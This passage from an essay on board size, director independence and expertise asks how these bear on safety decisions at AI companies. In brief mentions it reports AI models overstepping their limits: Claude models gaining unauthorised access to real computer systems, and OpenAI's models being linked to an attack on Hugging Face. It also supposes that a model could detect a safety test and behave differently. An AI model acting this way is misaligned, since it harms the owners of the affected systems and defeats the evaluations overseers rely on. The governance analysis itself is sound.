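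Guest's British sample is larger, covering 2,746 listed companies between 1981 and 2002, and gives a clearer idea of the size of the effect. An increase from six directors to seven was associated with a return on assets about 0.4 percentage points lower, where the average return was 11%. Profitability was highest with four to six directors, and companies with twelve earned about 4.4 points less than similar companies with five. Q and share returns, however, were highest at companies with three directors, the smallest boards in the sample. Guest concludes only that the best size is below ten. Because British boards do little to discipline managers, Guest attributes the pattern to poor communication and worse advice rather than weaker control of the chief executive.

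Eisenberg, Sundgren and Wells (1998), in *Larger Board Size and Decreasing Firm Value in Small Firms*, found a similar pattern among 879 Finnish companies with an average of only 3.7 directors. Most of these companies were probably run by their owners, so Jensen's worry about managers escaping control could hardly explain the result. According to Bennedsen and colleagues, even the study's most conservative estimate implied that adding a fourth director would cut the return on assets by about 11 percentage points, when the typical return was 13%. That seems too large an effect for one additional director to cause.

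Bennedsen and colleagues traced the figure to the Finnish study's assumption that belonging to a group of companies affected profits only through board size. Group members tend to have larger boards and lower profits, so the method counted the lower profits associated with group membership as an effect of board size. When Bennedsen and colleagues made the same assumption with Danish data, they also got an effect of 11 points.

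Their own method used the number of the chief executive's adult children. In 6,850 small and medium-sized Danish companies, most of them family businesses, each adult child was associated with 0.08 more directors, because relatives often sit on these boards. The number of children a chief executive had decades earlier should have little direct effect on profits, so it provides variation in board size that the company's performance did not cause. The estimated effect of board size was not significantly different from zero, and the results ruled out an effect near 11 points. In a simple comparison, companies with boards of three, four and five did equally well, while those with boards of six had returns 1.9 points lower and those with seven or more had returns 3.3 points lower. However, a family firm adding a relative to its board is a poor model for an AI company recruiting a security expert.

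### Companies that need larger boards

The result may depend on how much advice a company needs. *Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2007) found that Q rises with board size in complex companies and falls with it in simple ones, and that the number of outside directors accounts for the difference. It also found some evidence that companies that spend heavily on research have a higher Q when more insiders sit on the board, since insiders know the work. AI companies are both complex and research-heavy, so these findings are a reason for them to have more outsiders and more insiders.

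*Corporate Performance, Board Structure and its Determinants in the Banking Industry* (Adams and Mehran, 2005) likewise found that US banks with larger boards did not have a lower Q than their peers. Guest looked for the same exception in Britain but found that the negative effect of a large board was strongest among large companies.

The kind of complexity may explain some of the disagreement. Tim Loughran, Bill McDonald and Jun Yang counted how often 53 words that signal complexity appeared in US annual reports from 1995 to 2022, covering more than 75,000 company-years. Their *Board Size and Firm Complexity* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) reports that larger boards were associated with a higher Q where the complexity lay in accounting, hedging or the company's organisation, and with a lower Q where it lay in finance. They suggest that small boards suit specialised and confidential matters, while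 larger ones suit matters that need varied knowledge. A decision to release a dangerous model fits both descriptions, because the test results may be secret but judging them can take knowledge of biology, computer security and the law.

### Why these correlations mislead

All these comparisons are hard to interpret because companies choose the size of their boards. *Boards of Directors*, by Hermalin and Weisbach, illustrates the problem with a diagram in which a board's makeup and the company's results move together without one causing the other. An old company in a declining industry may have both a large board and a low value. Poor results can also lead to larger boards if companies in trouble add directors. The data could show a strong correlation between board size and results even if every company had already chosen the best size for its needs and would gain nothing by changing it.

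Studies that use better statistical methods still disagree about whether larger boards hurt company performance. Guest used a method that accounts for the influence of past profits on board size, and still found that companies with larger boards did worse. Wintoki applied the same method to more than 6,000 US companies in 2007 and found no relationship between board size and performance.

A German law offers a better test because it forces some companies to have larger boards than they want. German companies have a management board that runs the business and a supervisory board that appoints and oversees the managers. Since 1976, the law has required the supervisory board to have at least 12 members if the company has between 2,000 and 10,000 employees in Germany, and at least 16 if it has between 10,000 and 20,000. A company with 10,100 employees should be much like one with 9,900, except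 that its board is larger.

Jenter, Schmid and Urban (2023), in *Does Board Size Matter?*, compared companies on the two sides of this threshold between 1987 and 2016. Their main sample had 67 companies with between 7,500 and 12,500 German employees. At the threshold, return on assets dropped by 2 to 3 percentage points, against an average of 7%, and Q fell by about 0.2, against an average of 1.35. They found no significant drop at eight other employee counts, where the law changes nothing.

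Jenter and colleagues also studied the introduction of the law, comparing 38 companies that had to expand to at least 16 directors with 38 that had to have only 12. Returns at the first group fell by 1.3 to 2.0 points relative to the second. Their two tests used data from different decades and gave similar results, which matters because both samples are small. Managers could have kept their companies below 10,000 employees to avoid a larger board, but there was no cluster of companies just below that threshold. The damage was at least as large among companies that had not crossed the threshold recently, so it did not come from new directors needing time to settle in.

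These results concern boards of 12 and 16, so they provide little evidence about going from five directors to eight. Half the members of these boards represent employees, including union nominees, so some of the difficulty may come from interests that become more divided as the board grows. The outcome measured is also profit, not safety decisions.

### Worse judgment or more caution

Lower profits could be good for safety if they result from larger boards being more careful. Eisenberg and colleagues suggest that larger boards may be more careful because they usually have more outside directors. These directors' reputations suffer if a project fails, but they own few shares and gain little if it succeeds, so they may reject risky projects that would be profitable on average. That would be bad for shareholders but could benefit people who might be harmed by an AI model.

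The German evidence points to worse judgment on larger boards. Companies above the threshold had profit margins about 3 percentage points lower than those below it, which suggests weaker cost control. Their share prices also did 1.5 to 3.2 points worse when they announced acquisitions. These companies did not grow more slowly or make fewer acquisitions, though more cautious companies probably would have. If large boards make worse decisions in general, there is little reason to expect better ones about safety.

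The evidence for Jensen's fear about the chief executive is weaker. In US data, a chief executive's departure depends more strongly on poor results when the board is small. But Jenter and colleagues found no sign that larger boards replaced chief executives less often, paid them more or reacted less to poor profits. Their estimates are imprecise, so they could have missed a moderate effect.

Cheng (2008), in *Board size and the variability of corporate performance*, studied how much companies' results vary rather than how good they are. Companies with larger boards had steadier share returns, profits and Tobin's Q. They also spent less on research and carried out fewer acquisitions and restructurings. Cheng argues that a larger board needs more compromises to reach agreement, so its decisions are less extreme.

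Compromise can greatly reduce the chance of an extreme choice. Suppose each director's view of how much risk to accept misses the right level by a random amount, these errors have a correlation of 0.3, and the board settles on the average view. A lone director would accept too much risk by more than two standard deviations 2.3% of the time. The chance of an error that large falls to 0.13% for a board of five, 0.06% for nine and 0.03% for fifteen, so most of the reduction comes from going from one director to five.

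However, directors often cannot settle a release decision by averaging their views. They can limit a model to a few customers, but publishing its weights has no similar partial option. If some directors want to publish and others want to refuse, they might compromise by publishing with a warning, but the release would still be irreversible. Steady share prices are also weak evidence about the risk of disaster, because a company can have years of smooth results before a catastrophic failure.

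A board that finds large changes difficult will also find it difficult to pause development or dismiss the chief executive for safety reasons, since both are sharp breaks with current policy. If the company plans to release a new model every few months and the board rarely departs from that plan, its steadiness will not make it safe. Cheng's finding is also only a correlation, and the German companies forced to have larger boards did not make fewer acquisitions.

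### When discussion makes a group more extreme

Research on group polarisation seems to contradict Cheng. Discussion tends to move groups further in the direction their members already lean. In 1961 James Stoner asked management students how much risk a person should take in various dilemmas. After discussion, groups generally recommended more risk than their members had chosen alone. Later work showed that discussion can also make groups more cautious. In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni reported that French students who began with a favourable view of President de Gaulle grew more favourable after talking about him, while their mildly negative view of Americans became more negative.

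Psychologists usually give two reasons why discussion makes a group's views more extreme. In a group that leans one way, most of the new arguments each member hears favour that side. Members also compare themselves with one another, and some shift to hold the admired view a little more strongly than average.

Mock juries show the same pattern, and their decisions are closer to those of a board. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Daniel Kahneman had about 3,000 people judge personal injury cases, first alone and then in juries of six. Juries whose members leaned toward severe or lenient punishment ended up further in that direction than their median member. When juries set damages in dollars, they usually awarded more than the median member had wanted.

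These experiments are consistent with Cheng's results if groups mostly compromise when members start on opposite sides and mostly polarise when they start on the same side. An AI company's directors may well start on the same side, because people who join such a board usually believe in the company's products. Discussion could then make them more confident about a release than any of them was after reading the safety report alone. A sixth and seventh enthusiast would add more arguments for release. Asking directors to write down their views before the meeting would at least show how far the discussion had moved them.

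Adding directors helps if it brings in someone who is sceptical of rapid releases. Suppose 15% of the people a company might appoint are sceptics, and the company ignores this when choosing directors. A board of five then has a 56% chance of including a sceptic, and a board of fifteen has a 91% chance. The chance of having at least two, so that neither has to argue alone, rises from 16% to 68%. A larger board doesn't bring this benefit if the company screens out sceptics, and a company that wants two sceptics can appoint them to a board of five.

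### Experiments with small and large groups

In experiments, researchers set the size of each group, which avoids the problem that companies choose their own boards. The economists Alan Blinder and John Morgan had Princeton students act as central bankers. The simulated economy changed at an unannounced moment, and the students had to detect the change despite random noise and adjust interest rates. In *Are Two Heads Better than One?* (2005), Blinder and Morgan reported that groups of five made better decisions than individuals and needed no more data before acting.

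Clare Lombardelli, James Proudman and James Talbot ran a similar game with students at the London School of Economics and published the results in 2005. Committees of five again did better than individuals. Part of the gain came from cancelling out the worst players' choices, but another significant part seemed to come from members learning from one another's decisions. A board loses this second part if its directors do not speak or do not listen.

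Blinder and Morgan then tested size directly with students at Berkeley. In *Leadership in Groups* (2008), groups of eight did only slightly better than groups of four, and groups with a designated leader did no better than groups without one. This experiment is the closest experimental evidence for boards of the size that AI companies have, and it suggests that doubling such a group changes little. But the students got quick feedback and didn't have to please a chief executive. They also all saw the same data, so the experiment couldn't test the main argument for a larger board, which is that new members know something the others don't.

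Research on juries compares larger groups. In a 1997 meta-analysis, Michael Saks and Mollie Weighner Marti combined 17 studies of juries with six and twelve members. Twelve-person juries deliberated longer than six-person juries, more often failed to agree and were more likely to include a member of a minority group. They may also have remembered the testimony more accurately. Unlike directors, jurors are strangers who decide a single case together, so they have less reason to avoid conflict.

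How a board deadlock affects safety depends on what happens by default. A deadlock blocks a model's release if the board must approve it, but allows the release if management can proceed unless the board objects. A deadlock over dismissing the chief executive leaves them in place. A company that enlarges its board should therefore check what happens when the board cannot decide.

### The boards of the AI companies

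Four boards that oversee leading AI developers ranged from five to fifteen members in 2025. The last column shows how many votes are needed for a simple majority if every director attends.

| Board | Directors | Date | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 | December 2025 | 3 |
| OpenAI's nonprofit | 8 | December 2025 | 5 |
| Alphabet, owner of Google | 10 | June 2025 | 6 |
| Meta | 15 | June 2025 | 8 |

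These counts hold only for the dates shown, and Anthropic has since enlarged its board. For comparison, Jenter and colleagues cite research showing that the average board of a US listed company has shrunk from 11 members to 9 since the 1950s, although companies have grown much larger.

Modest growth poses little risk to a board of five. Bennedsen and colleagues found no penalty for larger size among boards of three to five, and Yermack found no consistent relation between board size and company value below six directors. A board of seven or eight would still be within the range Jensen recommended. Growth would also make decisions depend less on which directors attend. Under Delaware's default quorum, two directors can bind a board of five, so one absence or conflict of interest matters a great deal.

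The evidence gives no strong reason for a board of eight, such as OpenAI's, to grow or shrink. An even number makes ties possible, and under majority rule a tied motion fails. Four of OpenAI's directors could therefore block a release that needed the board's approval, or keep a chief executive whom the other four wanted to dismiss. Alphabet's ten directors are at the top of the range supported by the British and American studies, but the findings differ on whether large, complex companies do better with more directors.

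Meta's 15-member board is close in size to the 16-member German boards, for which the causal evidence is strongest. One difference is that Meta has a controlling shareholder. Jenter and colleagues found that a large shareholder may reduce the harm from a large board, though their estimates were too imprecise to be statistically significant. They suggest that such a shareholder can choose compatible directors and reduce the number of competing views. Fewer competing views might help Meta's profits, but would remove the main safety benefit of a large board.

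A five-person board that lacks expertise in, say, biological weapons can add an expert, but a board of fifteen would probably do better to replace a director than to add another. When countries introduced gender quotas for boards, most companies likewise replaced men instead of adding seats.

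## Whether independent directors judge better

Replacing a director improves a board only if the new director judges better, and reformers have usually expected independent directors to do so. A director who doesn't rely on the chief executive should find it easier to oppose them. But a director with few ties to a company tends to know less about it. Studies of this trade-off have reached different conclusions, partly because they use different definitions of independence.

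### Four kinds of independence

A director's legal independence depends on employment and contracts with the company. *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2007) summarises the US stock exchange rules of 2003. Under those rules, an independent director has no material relationship with the company, and neither the director nor a close relative has worked there in the previous three years.

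Anthropic (2026) requires the LTBT's trustees to be financially disinterested, which is stricter because it rules out any stake whose value depends on the company's success. Social independence means having no friendship or similar bond with the chief executive. A director may also owe their seat to the chief executive. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, call directors "co-opted" if they joined after the chief executive took office, since the chief executive probably had a say in choosing them.

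Take an invented director, Ellen Marsh, a retired telephone executive who sits on the board of a listed AI company.

| Question | Marsh's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does she have a job or contract with the company? | No, and she never has | Passes |
| Does her wealth depend on its success? | Yes, a fifth of her savings is in a fund that owns its shares | Fails |
| Is she a friend of the chief executive? | Yes, since university | Fails |
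| Does she owe her seat to the chief executive? | No, she joined two years before the chief executive took over | Passes |

Marsh would normally count as independent under the exchange rules, because owning shares doesn't by itself disqualify a director. To serve as an LTBT trustee, she would have to sell her holding in the fund, but she would still have the friendship.

*Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* (2017) describes companies that met the 2003 rules without replacing anyone, because the new definition reclassified directors they already had as independent. The definition also misses some ties between directors and companies. *Affiliated Corporate Donations and Director Independence* found more excessive pay for chief executives at companies that donated to charities linked to members of the board's pay committee.

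### Profits and dismissals

If independence improved judgment in general, companies with more independent boards should perform better. Bhagat and Black (1998), in *The Non-Correlation between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance*, tested this on large American companies, measuring independence as the share of independent directors minus the share of insiders. Companies with more independent boards did no better than others. Unprofitable companies tended to make their boards more independent, but there was no sign that this helped. Bhagat and Bolton (2013), in *Director Ownership, Governance, and Performance*, found that the relationship between independence and operating performance was negative before 2002 and positive afterwards, which is too inconsistent to support a general rule.

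Studies of dismissals are more relevant to safety. In *Outside directors and CEO turnover* (1988), Weisbach found that chief executives' departures were more closely tied to poor results when outsiders held over 60% of the seats than when they held under 40%. In Britain, a 1992 code recommended at least three outside directors and a chair who was not the chief executive. Dahya, McConnell and Travlos found that departures became more closely tied to poor results after the code, mainly at companies that adopted it. But the companies in both studies chose their own boards, and a company that already meant to be strict with its chief executive may have recruited more outsiders.

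Guo and Masulis (2013), in *Board Structure and Monitoring*, avoided much of this problem by studying companies that had little choice about adding independent directors. The 2003 rules required most listed US companies to have a majority of independent directors. They also required the nominating committee, which proposes new directors, to be entirely independent. Guo and Masulis followed 1,231 companies between 1996 and 2009 and compared those that had to change with similar companies in the same industry that already complied.

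Before the rules, a fall in a company's performance from the top quarter of the sample to the bottom quarter raised the chance of a forced departure by an estimated 1.5 percentage points at companies without an independent majority. After the rules, that increase grew by an estimated 2.4 points, relative to the change at companies that already complied.

An independent nominating committee had an effect of about 2 points, and it mattered even where the board already had an independent majority. The effect was larger where the chief executive had sat on the committee. Changes to the audit and pay committees made no significant difference. This suggests that directors become tougher partly because the chief executive no longer helps choose them.

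An extra 2.4 points means about one more dismissal for every 42 such falls in performance, so even these boards kept nearly every chief executive who did badly. More dismissals don't necessarily mean better decisions. *Governance and CEO Turnover* (Fisman et al., 2014) suggests that boards make mistakes when shareholders heavily influence them, and cites research in which boards blamed chief executives for events the executives couldn't control. This could work against safety at an AI company. A chief executive who delays a model for six months of tests will probably report worse results, and independent directors who answer to shareholders may punish them for it.

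Independent directors also need enough time for the job. Fich and Shivdasani (2006), in *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?*, found that independent boards on which most outside directors held three or more directorships reacted to poor results no more strongly than boards dominated by insiders. Other directors leave when they are most needed. Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz, in *The Dark Side of Outside Directors*, found that companies performed worse and were more likely to restate their earnings after an outside director left unexpectedly. They argue that some directors resign to protect their reputations when they see trouble coming. A worried director who leaves an AI company for this reason gives up a vote at a time when it might affect a safety decision.

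### Friends and appointees

Hwang and Kim's *It pays to have friends* (2009) assessed board independence using social ties as well as the usual financial and family ones. By the usual definition, 87% of boards were independent, but only 62% were when social ties also counted. Companies whose boards met the stricter definition paid their chief executives less and tied pay and dismissal more closely to performance.

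Coles and colleagues examined when directors had joined relative to the chief executive. In their data on large, medium-sized and small listed US companies from 1996 to 2010, an average of 47% of directors had joined after the chief executive. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, the link between poor results and the chief executive's dismissal was about two thirds weaker. The share of legally independent directors explained very little. Oversight was stricter where more independent directors had joined before the chief executive, but such directors held only about a third of the seats.

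One objection is that a chief executive who has lasted ten years will have seen most of the board replaced, and may have lasted because they are good at the job. Coles and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis after removing the part of co-option explained by the chief executive's time in office, and got similar results. Companies often describe dismissals as voluntary, so the study used a crude measure that counted every chief executive who left before the age of 60 as dismissed.

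These results seem to conflict with those of Guo and Masulis. When the exchange rules forced companies to add independent directors, the new directors joined under the current chief executive, which increased co-option. Coles and colleagues use this change as evidence that co-option weakens oversight, while Guo and Masulis find that the same rules strengthened oversight. Nominating committees may explain the difference. According to Guo and Masulis, 95% of the companies without an independent majority had also lacked an independent nominating committee. Once a company had such a committee, a director could join after the chief executive without owing the seat to the chief executive.

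Co-opted boards may also have advantages. *The bright side of co‐opted boards* linked them to more innovation. The proposed explanation is that chief executives take more risks in research when they worry less about losing their jobs. The head of an AI company could use that freedom to fund costly safety research or to train a more dangerous model.

### Share prices and minutes

Share price changes after a director dies suddenly can show what the director was worth, because the company's problems didn't cause the death. *The value of independent directors* (Nguyen and Nielsen, 2010) studied such deaths in the US between 1994 and 2007. A summary by the Hong Kong university HKUST (2011) reports 229 deaths, including 108 of independent directors. Share prices fell by an average of 0.85% after an independent director died, or about $35 million at the average company. They fell further if the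 director had held the board's swing vote.

The share price reaction to a director's death was 1.8 percentage points less negative if the current chief executive had appointed the director, a difference larger than the average fall. The reaction was also 0.16 points less negative for each year the director had served. Fogel, Ma and Morck's *Powerful Independent Directors* found a significant fall only after the deaths of well-connected independent directors, who may have better information and more credibility when they challenge a chief executive. Investors seem to see little value in independent directors whom the chief executive chose, though share prices reflect only what investors think a director was worth to shareholders.

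Board minutes show more directly what directors do. *What do boards really do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2013) examines the minutes of eleven companies in which the Israeli government held a large stake. The boards disagreed with the chief executive only 2.5% of the time, and they were given only one option on 99% of issues. But they asked for further information on 8% of issues and took an initiative on 8.1%. In 63% of meetings, they did one of these things or voted against the chief executive's position at least once.

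In a summary of their working paper, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach report that four chief executives left during the period, and that boards clearly forced out at least two without any public sign of it. They also found in the working paper that 96.7% of votes were unanimous. In the earlier example of seven directors who judge independently, all seven would approve a safe model only 21% of the time. Most of the issues in the minutes were surely easier than judging whether a model is safe, and discussion can settle disagreements before a vote. But an outsider can learn very little from votes this uniform about what each director thought.

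Considering only one option may be a bigger problem for a board than the lack of dissent. If management proposes releasing a model to everyone, the directors may never discuss releasing it to a few hundred testers first.

### Why a chief executive may tell an independent board less

Directors depend on the chief executive for much of what they know. Adams and Ferreira (2005), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, built a model in which this dependence can make an independent board worse for shareholders. The board both advises the chief executive and can overrule them. The model has three steps:

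1. The chief executive learns which projects are possible and decides whether to tell the board.
2. The directors investigate and decide how closely to monitor. They can work out which project is best only if they know which ones are possible.
3. The directors sometimes take control and choose the project. Otherwise the chief executive chooses after hearing their advice.

The chief executive wants a slightly different project from the one best for shareholders, and also values being in control. Sharing information with the directors gets the chief executive better advice, but it also gives the directors more reason to intervene. More independent directors intervene more readily, so sharing information with them is riskier for the chief executive.

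Let *I* be the board's independence, from 0 to 1, and *b* the value the chief executive places on control. Let *V*₀ be the uncertainty about the best project if the chief executive keeps quiet, and *V*₁ the uncertainty that remains after informed advice, both measured as variances. Sharing reduces the uncertainty by *V*₀ − *V*₁. It also raises the chance of losing control by *I* × *V*₁. Losing control costs the chief executive *b*, less *V*₁, because an informed board that takes over will at least choose without any uncertainty. The chief executive therefore shares information if

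*V*₀ − *V*₁ ≥ *I* × *V*₁ × (*b* − *V*₁).

If *b* is large enough, the chief executive won't share information with boards above a certain level of independence. Suppose the best project lies somewhere between 0 and 1, the loss from a wrong choice is the square of its distance from the best project, and the chief executive's favourite is 0.05 away from the best. Then *V*₀ is 0.083 and *V*₁ is 0.016. If *b* is 8, the chief executive shares information only with boards whose independence is 0.53 or less. Shareholders' average loss is then 0.018. A fully independent board gets no information from the chief executive, and if it can't find out for itself, the average loss is 0.086, nearly five times as much.

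The example's result depends heavily on its assumptions. If *b* were below about 4.2, the chief executive would talk even to a fully independent board, and 4.2 is more than four times the largest loss that a wrong choice between 0 and 1 could cause. The informed board also takes control only about 1% of the time, so nearly all of its value comes from advice. A board that oversees a dangerous technology is valuable largely because it can refuse, so a friendly, fully informed board that never refuses would not protect the public.

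The worry about silence still applies, because a chief executive who is determined to release a risky AI model has the most to lose by describing its risks. Threatening to punish silence may not help because, as Adams and Ferreira point out, part-time directors may not know what information to ask for. They also consider a two-board system, common in parts of Europe, in which one board advises and the other monitors. The chief executive can then speak freely to the advisers without helping the monitors to intervene. In their model, greater board independence can harm shareholders only when one board does both jobs.

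A later model, *Biased Boards* (2024), predicts friendlier boards where the chief executive starts with a large information advantage. It also predicts that shareholders will often combine a friendly board with a generous grant of shares, which gives the chief executive less reason to grow the company for its own sake. At an AI company, that combination would align the chief executive's interests more closely with those of shareholders, but not with those of the public.

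### Whether outsiders can learn enough about frontier AI

In *When are outside directors effective?*, Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010) studied companies that new rules had forced to add outside directors. Performance improved where outsiders could easily learn about the company and worsened where this was hard.

Stock analysts are outsiders too, so in their 2007 draft Duchin and colleagues assumed that a company is hard for outsiders to understand if few analysts follow it, if they predict its profits badly or if they disagree with one another. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of outside directors went with a return on assets 2.2 percentage points lower at companies that were hard to understand and 1.6 points higher at companies that were easy to understand. Averaged over all the companies, outside directors neither helped nor hurt, which may explain why Bhagat and Black found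 no effect.

In most respects, frontier AI companies are hard for independent directors to assess. The companies keep their training methods secret, directors need technical knowledge to interpret test results, and a model's abilities can change between quarterly meetings. An independent director who reads only management's summary may object to a safe model or approve a dangerous one.

However, Duchin and colleagues distinguish between what insiders know but outsiders don't and what nobody knows. Only the first is a reason to prefer insiders, and much of what matters for AI safety falls into the second group. For example, in the week before OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own models, its executives were no better able to stop it than its directors were.

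A board can also pay for information about safety. Anthropic disclosed on July 30, 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, and later said it planned an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A board could commission such a review before a release instead of after an incident. Directors who know the industry also become informed more easily. *Industry Expertise of Independent Directors and Board Monitoring* (Wang, Xie and Zhu, 2015) found less manipulation of reported earnings where independent directors with industry experience sat on the audit committee.

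Independence is therefore likely to improve an AI company's safety decisions only if directors can get evidence without going through the chief executive. Adding outsiders who all depend on the same management briefing would have the drawbacks that Duchin and colleagues found and few of the benefits.

### Ties at OpenAI and Anthropic

In December 2025, seven of the eight directors of OpenAI's nonprofit also sat on the board of its for-profit company. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chaired the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). With all eight directors present, the nonprofit's board needed five votes to act, so at least four had to come from people who also sat on the company's board. Those four would be a majority of the company's seven directors, so the nonprofit's board couldn't overrule the company's board unless at least one director voted differently in the two roles.

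The overlap solves the information problem, because the nonprofit's directors know whatever the company's directors know. But OpenAI could get most of that benefit without overlapping boards. Its agreement with California's attorney general lets Kolter attend the company's board meetings as an observer. Other nonprofit directors could also attend as observers, which would keep them informed without making them review their own decisions.

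Several of OpenAI's directors also had business interests elsewhere in the AI industry at that time. Bret Taylor, the chair, ran Sierra, a start-up that sells AI agents for customer service. Adam D'Angelo ran Quora, whose Poe service offers models from OpenAI and its rivals. Adebayo Ogunlesi led Global Infrastructure Partners, which invests in data centres. A director with such interests can still be legally independent if their business ties to OpenAI aren't material. These interests can also favour different decisions, since a data centre investor gains when AI companies build more, while a company that sells rival models might gain if OpenAI held one back.

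OpenAI's nonprofit board also has a high share of co-opted directors. Six of its eight directors in December 2025, or 75%, had joined after Sam Altman became chief executive in 2019, compared with an average of 47% in the study by Coles and colleagues. The 75% figure may overstate Altman's influence. Fan and Nguyen recount that OpenAI announced Taylor's appointment as part of the agreement that brought Altman back in November 2023, so Altman did not simply choose him.

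The same measure is not very informative about Anthropic, because a founder has led the company from the start and nearly every outside director joined later. Who chose those directors matters more. The LTBT elects a majority of the board, and existing trustees choose new trustees "in consultation with Anthropic". The trust works like an independent nominating committee if managers can only comment on candidates, but if they can in effect block one, it is closer to the committees that include the chief executive, where Guo and Masulis found the most room for improvement.

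Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's move from the trust to a job at Anthropic exposed a gap in these tests. Anthropic announced his appointment as a trustee on January 21, 2026, and he left in August to become the company's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Cuéllar had to be financially disinterested while he was a trustee, and nothing public suggests that he favoured management. But a trustee who hopes for a job at the company has a reason to please the people who could offer it, even if the trustee owns no shares. The stock exchange rules cover employment in the past three years but not the prospect of a future job. With only four trustees in October 2026, one trustee's hope of a job could affect a large share of the votes.

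Gifts to charity could create another tie that the rules miss. Kahn reports that Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares into a fund that will donate to philanthropic organisations, and the LTBT's chair runs a global health charity. The research on corporate donations suggests a grant to a trustee's own organisation could weaken oversight, even though it would give the trustee no financial stake in Anthropic. Anthropic could avoid this by barring such grants.

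### Safety teams with the protections of an independent agency

Independent directors can't check a chief executive's safety decisions well if the employees who inform them depend on that chief executive. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, described this problem at OpenAI. The company's Preparedness Team tested models for dangerous abilities and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to send a case to the company's leaders and the board. The chief executive appointed the group's members after consulting the board, the membership rotated every year, and nothing protected members from removal.

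Caputo's remedy borrows from US agencies such as the Federal Reserve. As he describes it, the Federal Reserve's leaders serve staggered 14-year terms, the president can remove them only for cause, and the agency gets its money from interest on government securities instead of from Congress. An AI company could require its board to approve appointments to the safety group, protect the group's members from removal, and fund their work with money set aside so that it doesn't depend on the company's growth.

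The proposal fits the evidence well. Guo and Masulis found that oversight improves when the chief executive does not help choose the overseers. Adams and Ferreira's model suggests that strict directors do less damage when they have their own source of information, and a protected safety group would give them one.

Caputo concedes that protected teams would slow a company down and take resources from useful products. He also notes that US courts had been turning against independent agencies, on the ground that they obstruct the executive. He replies that the executive branch is at least meant to serve the public, whereas an AI company's pursuit of profit can conflict with the public good. If nobody could remove a safety group's members, they could also hold back safe models for years by raising too many false alarms. That danger is much smaller if the protection covers only people who test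 and report, and the board keeps the power to decide.

A company's protections are also easier to undo than an agency's. Congress has to pass a law to change an agency's statute, but a board could drop an internal policy at its next meeting. The protections would be harder to undo if they were written into the company's certificate of incorporation, which takes a shareholder vote to amend, or into an agreement with a regulator.

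Fourteen-year terms like the Federal Reserve's may be too long. Investors in Nguyen and Nielsen's study valued independent directors less the longer they had served. At 0.16 percentage points a year, the decline over 14 years would be 2.2 points, more than twice the average fall in share price after an independent director died suddenly. Shorter, non-renewable terms would limit how familiar members become with management and prevent them from seeking reappointment. With five members on staggered five-year terms, a chief executive who gained control over appointments would still need three years to replace a majority.

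Fixed terms and protection from removal would not have prevented a move like Cuéllar's, because members could still leave for a better job. A company could bar trustees and protected safety staff from taking its executive posts for two years after they leave. Some good candidates might then refuse to serve, but those who accepted would have less reason to please management.

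## What expertise directors need

A protected safety team can send the board honest reports, but the directors still have to understand them. Expertise can mean technical knowledge of AI, experience managing catastrophic risk, or experience running or governing large organisations. Few people have all three, so a board usually has to combine directors with different expertise.

### When a safety report arrives

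Suppose management wants to release a new model in two weeks and sends the directors a safety report. The safety team asked 40 people without scientific training to plan how to produce a dangerous virus, and the 20 who used the model did about as well as the 20 who didn't. A filter will block most questions about dangerous biology, and staff will monitor accounts for suspicious use.

A director with technical knowledge of AI can judge whether the tests support the conclusion. Such a director would ask whether the testers had disabled the model's trained refusals, since a model that declines a request may still be able to fulfil it, and whether the model had detected the test and behaved differently. They would also notice that the experiment, with only 20 people in each group, would usually miss a rise in the success rate from 10% to 25%.

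A director who has managed catastrophic risk, perhaps in nuclear power or aviation, would assume that the tests are wrong and ask what happens then. Suppose the filter and the monitoring each miss one dangerous request in 100. If their failures are unrelated, both miss the same request only once in 10,000. But if a single trick of wording gets one dangerous request in 1,000 past both, they miss the same request 11 times as often. This director would also ask who can shut the model down at night, and how quickly.

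A director who has run a large organisation would ask who wrote the report, whether their bonus depends on the release, and whether anyone on the safety team disagreed. This director also knows how to turn "we will keep monitoring" into a condition with a deadline and a named person responsible.

Technical knowledge is probably the easiest of these to buy, because a board can hire an outside evaluator. But directors need some themselves to know which tests to ask for and what to do when evaluators disagree.

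### Expert directors in the banking crisis

Banks offer the best evidence on expert directors because their risks are technical and the 2007–2008 financial crisis tested many boards at once. In *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence*, Hau and Thum (2009) studied the supervisory boards of the 29 largest German banks. They scored 593 members on 14 criteria covering education, financial experience and management experience, then compared the scores with losses at the 25 banks with usable figures.

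In Hau and Thum's study of 25 banks, those whose boards had more financial experience lost less. Hau and Thum report that losses relative to assets were 46% lower when board financial experience was one standard deviation higher, but they treated a difference in logarithms as a percentage, and the correct figure is 37%. Neither education nor management experience made a significant difference. This suggests that general business ability can't replace knowledge of the subject, though 25 banks are too few to settle the question.

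Many of the inexperienced members sat on the boards of state-owned banks, which often gave seats to politicians and officials. Among members who represented the owners, 37% at private banks had worked in a bank, compared with 14% at state-owned ones. Only 3% at state-owned banks had worked in US financial markets, where much of the trouble began.

A reckless chief executive might prefer directors who don't ask questions, in which case recklessness would explain both the weak board and the losses. Hau and Thum tried to rule this out by using only the differences in experience that came from state ownership and political appointments, which a chief executive doesn't control. They still found a link between inexperience and losses. But the method works only if state ownership affected losses only through the directors' inexperience. State-owned banks also earned less from their ordinary business,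 which may have pushed them towards riskier investments.

US banks showed nearly the opposite pattern. Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014), in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, found that banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk and did slightly better than other banks before the financial crisis, but did worse during it. The results were not due to powerful chief executives picking experts who would approve their plans.

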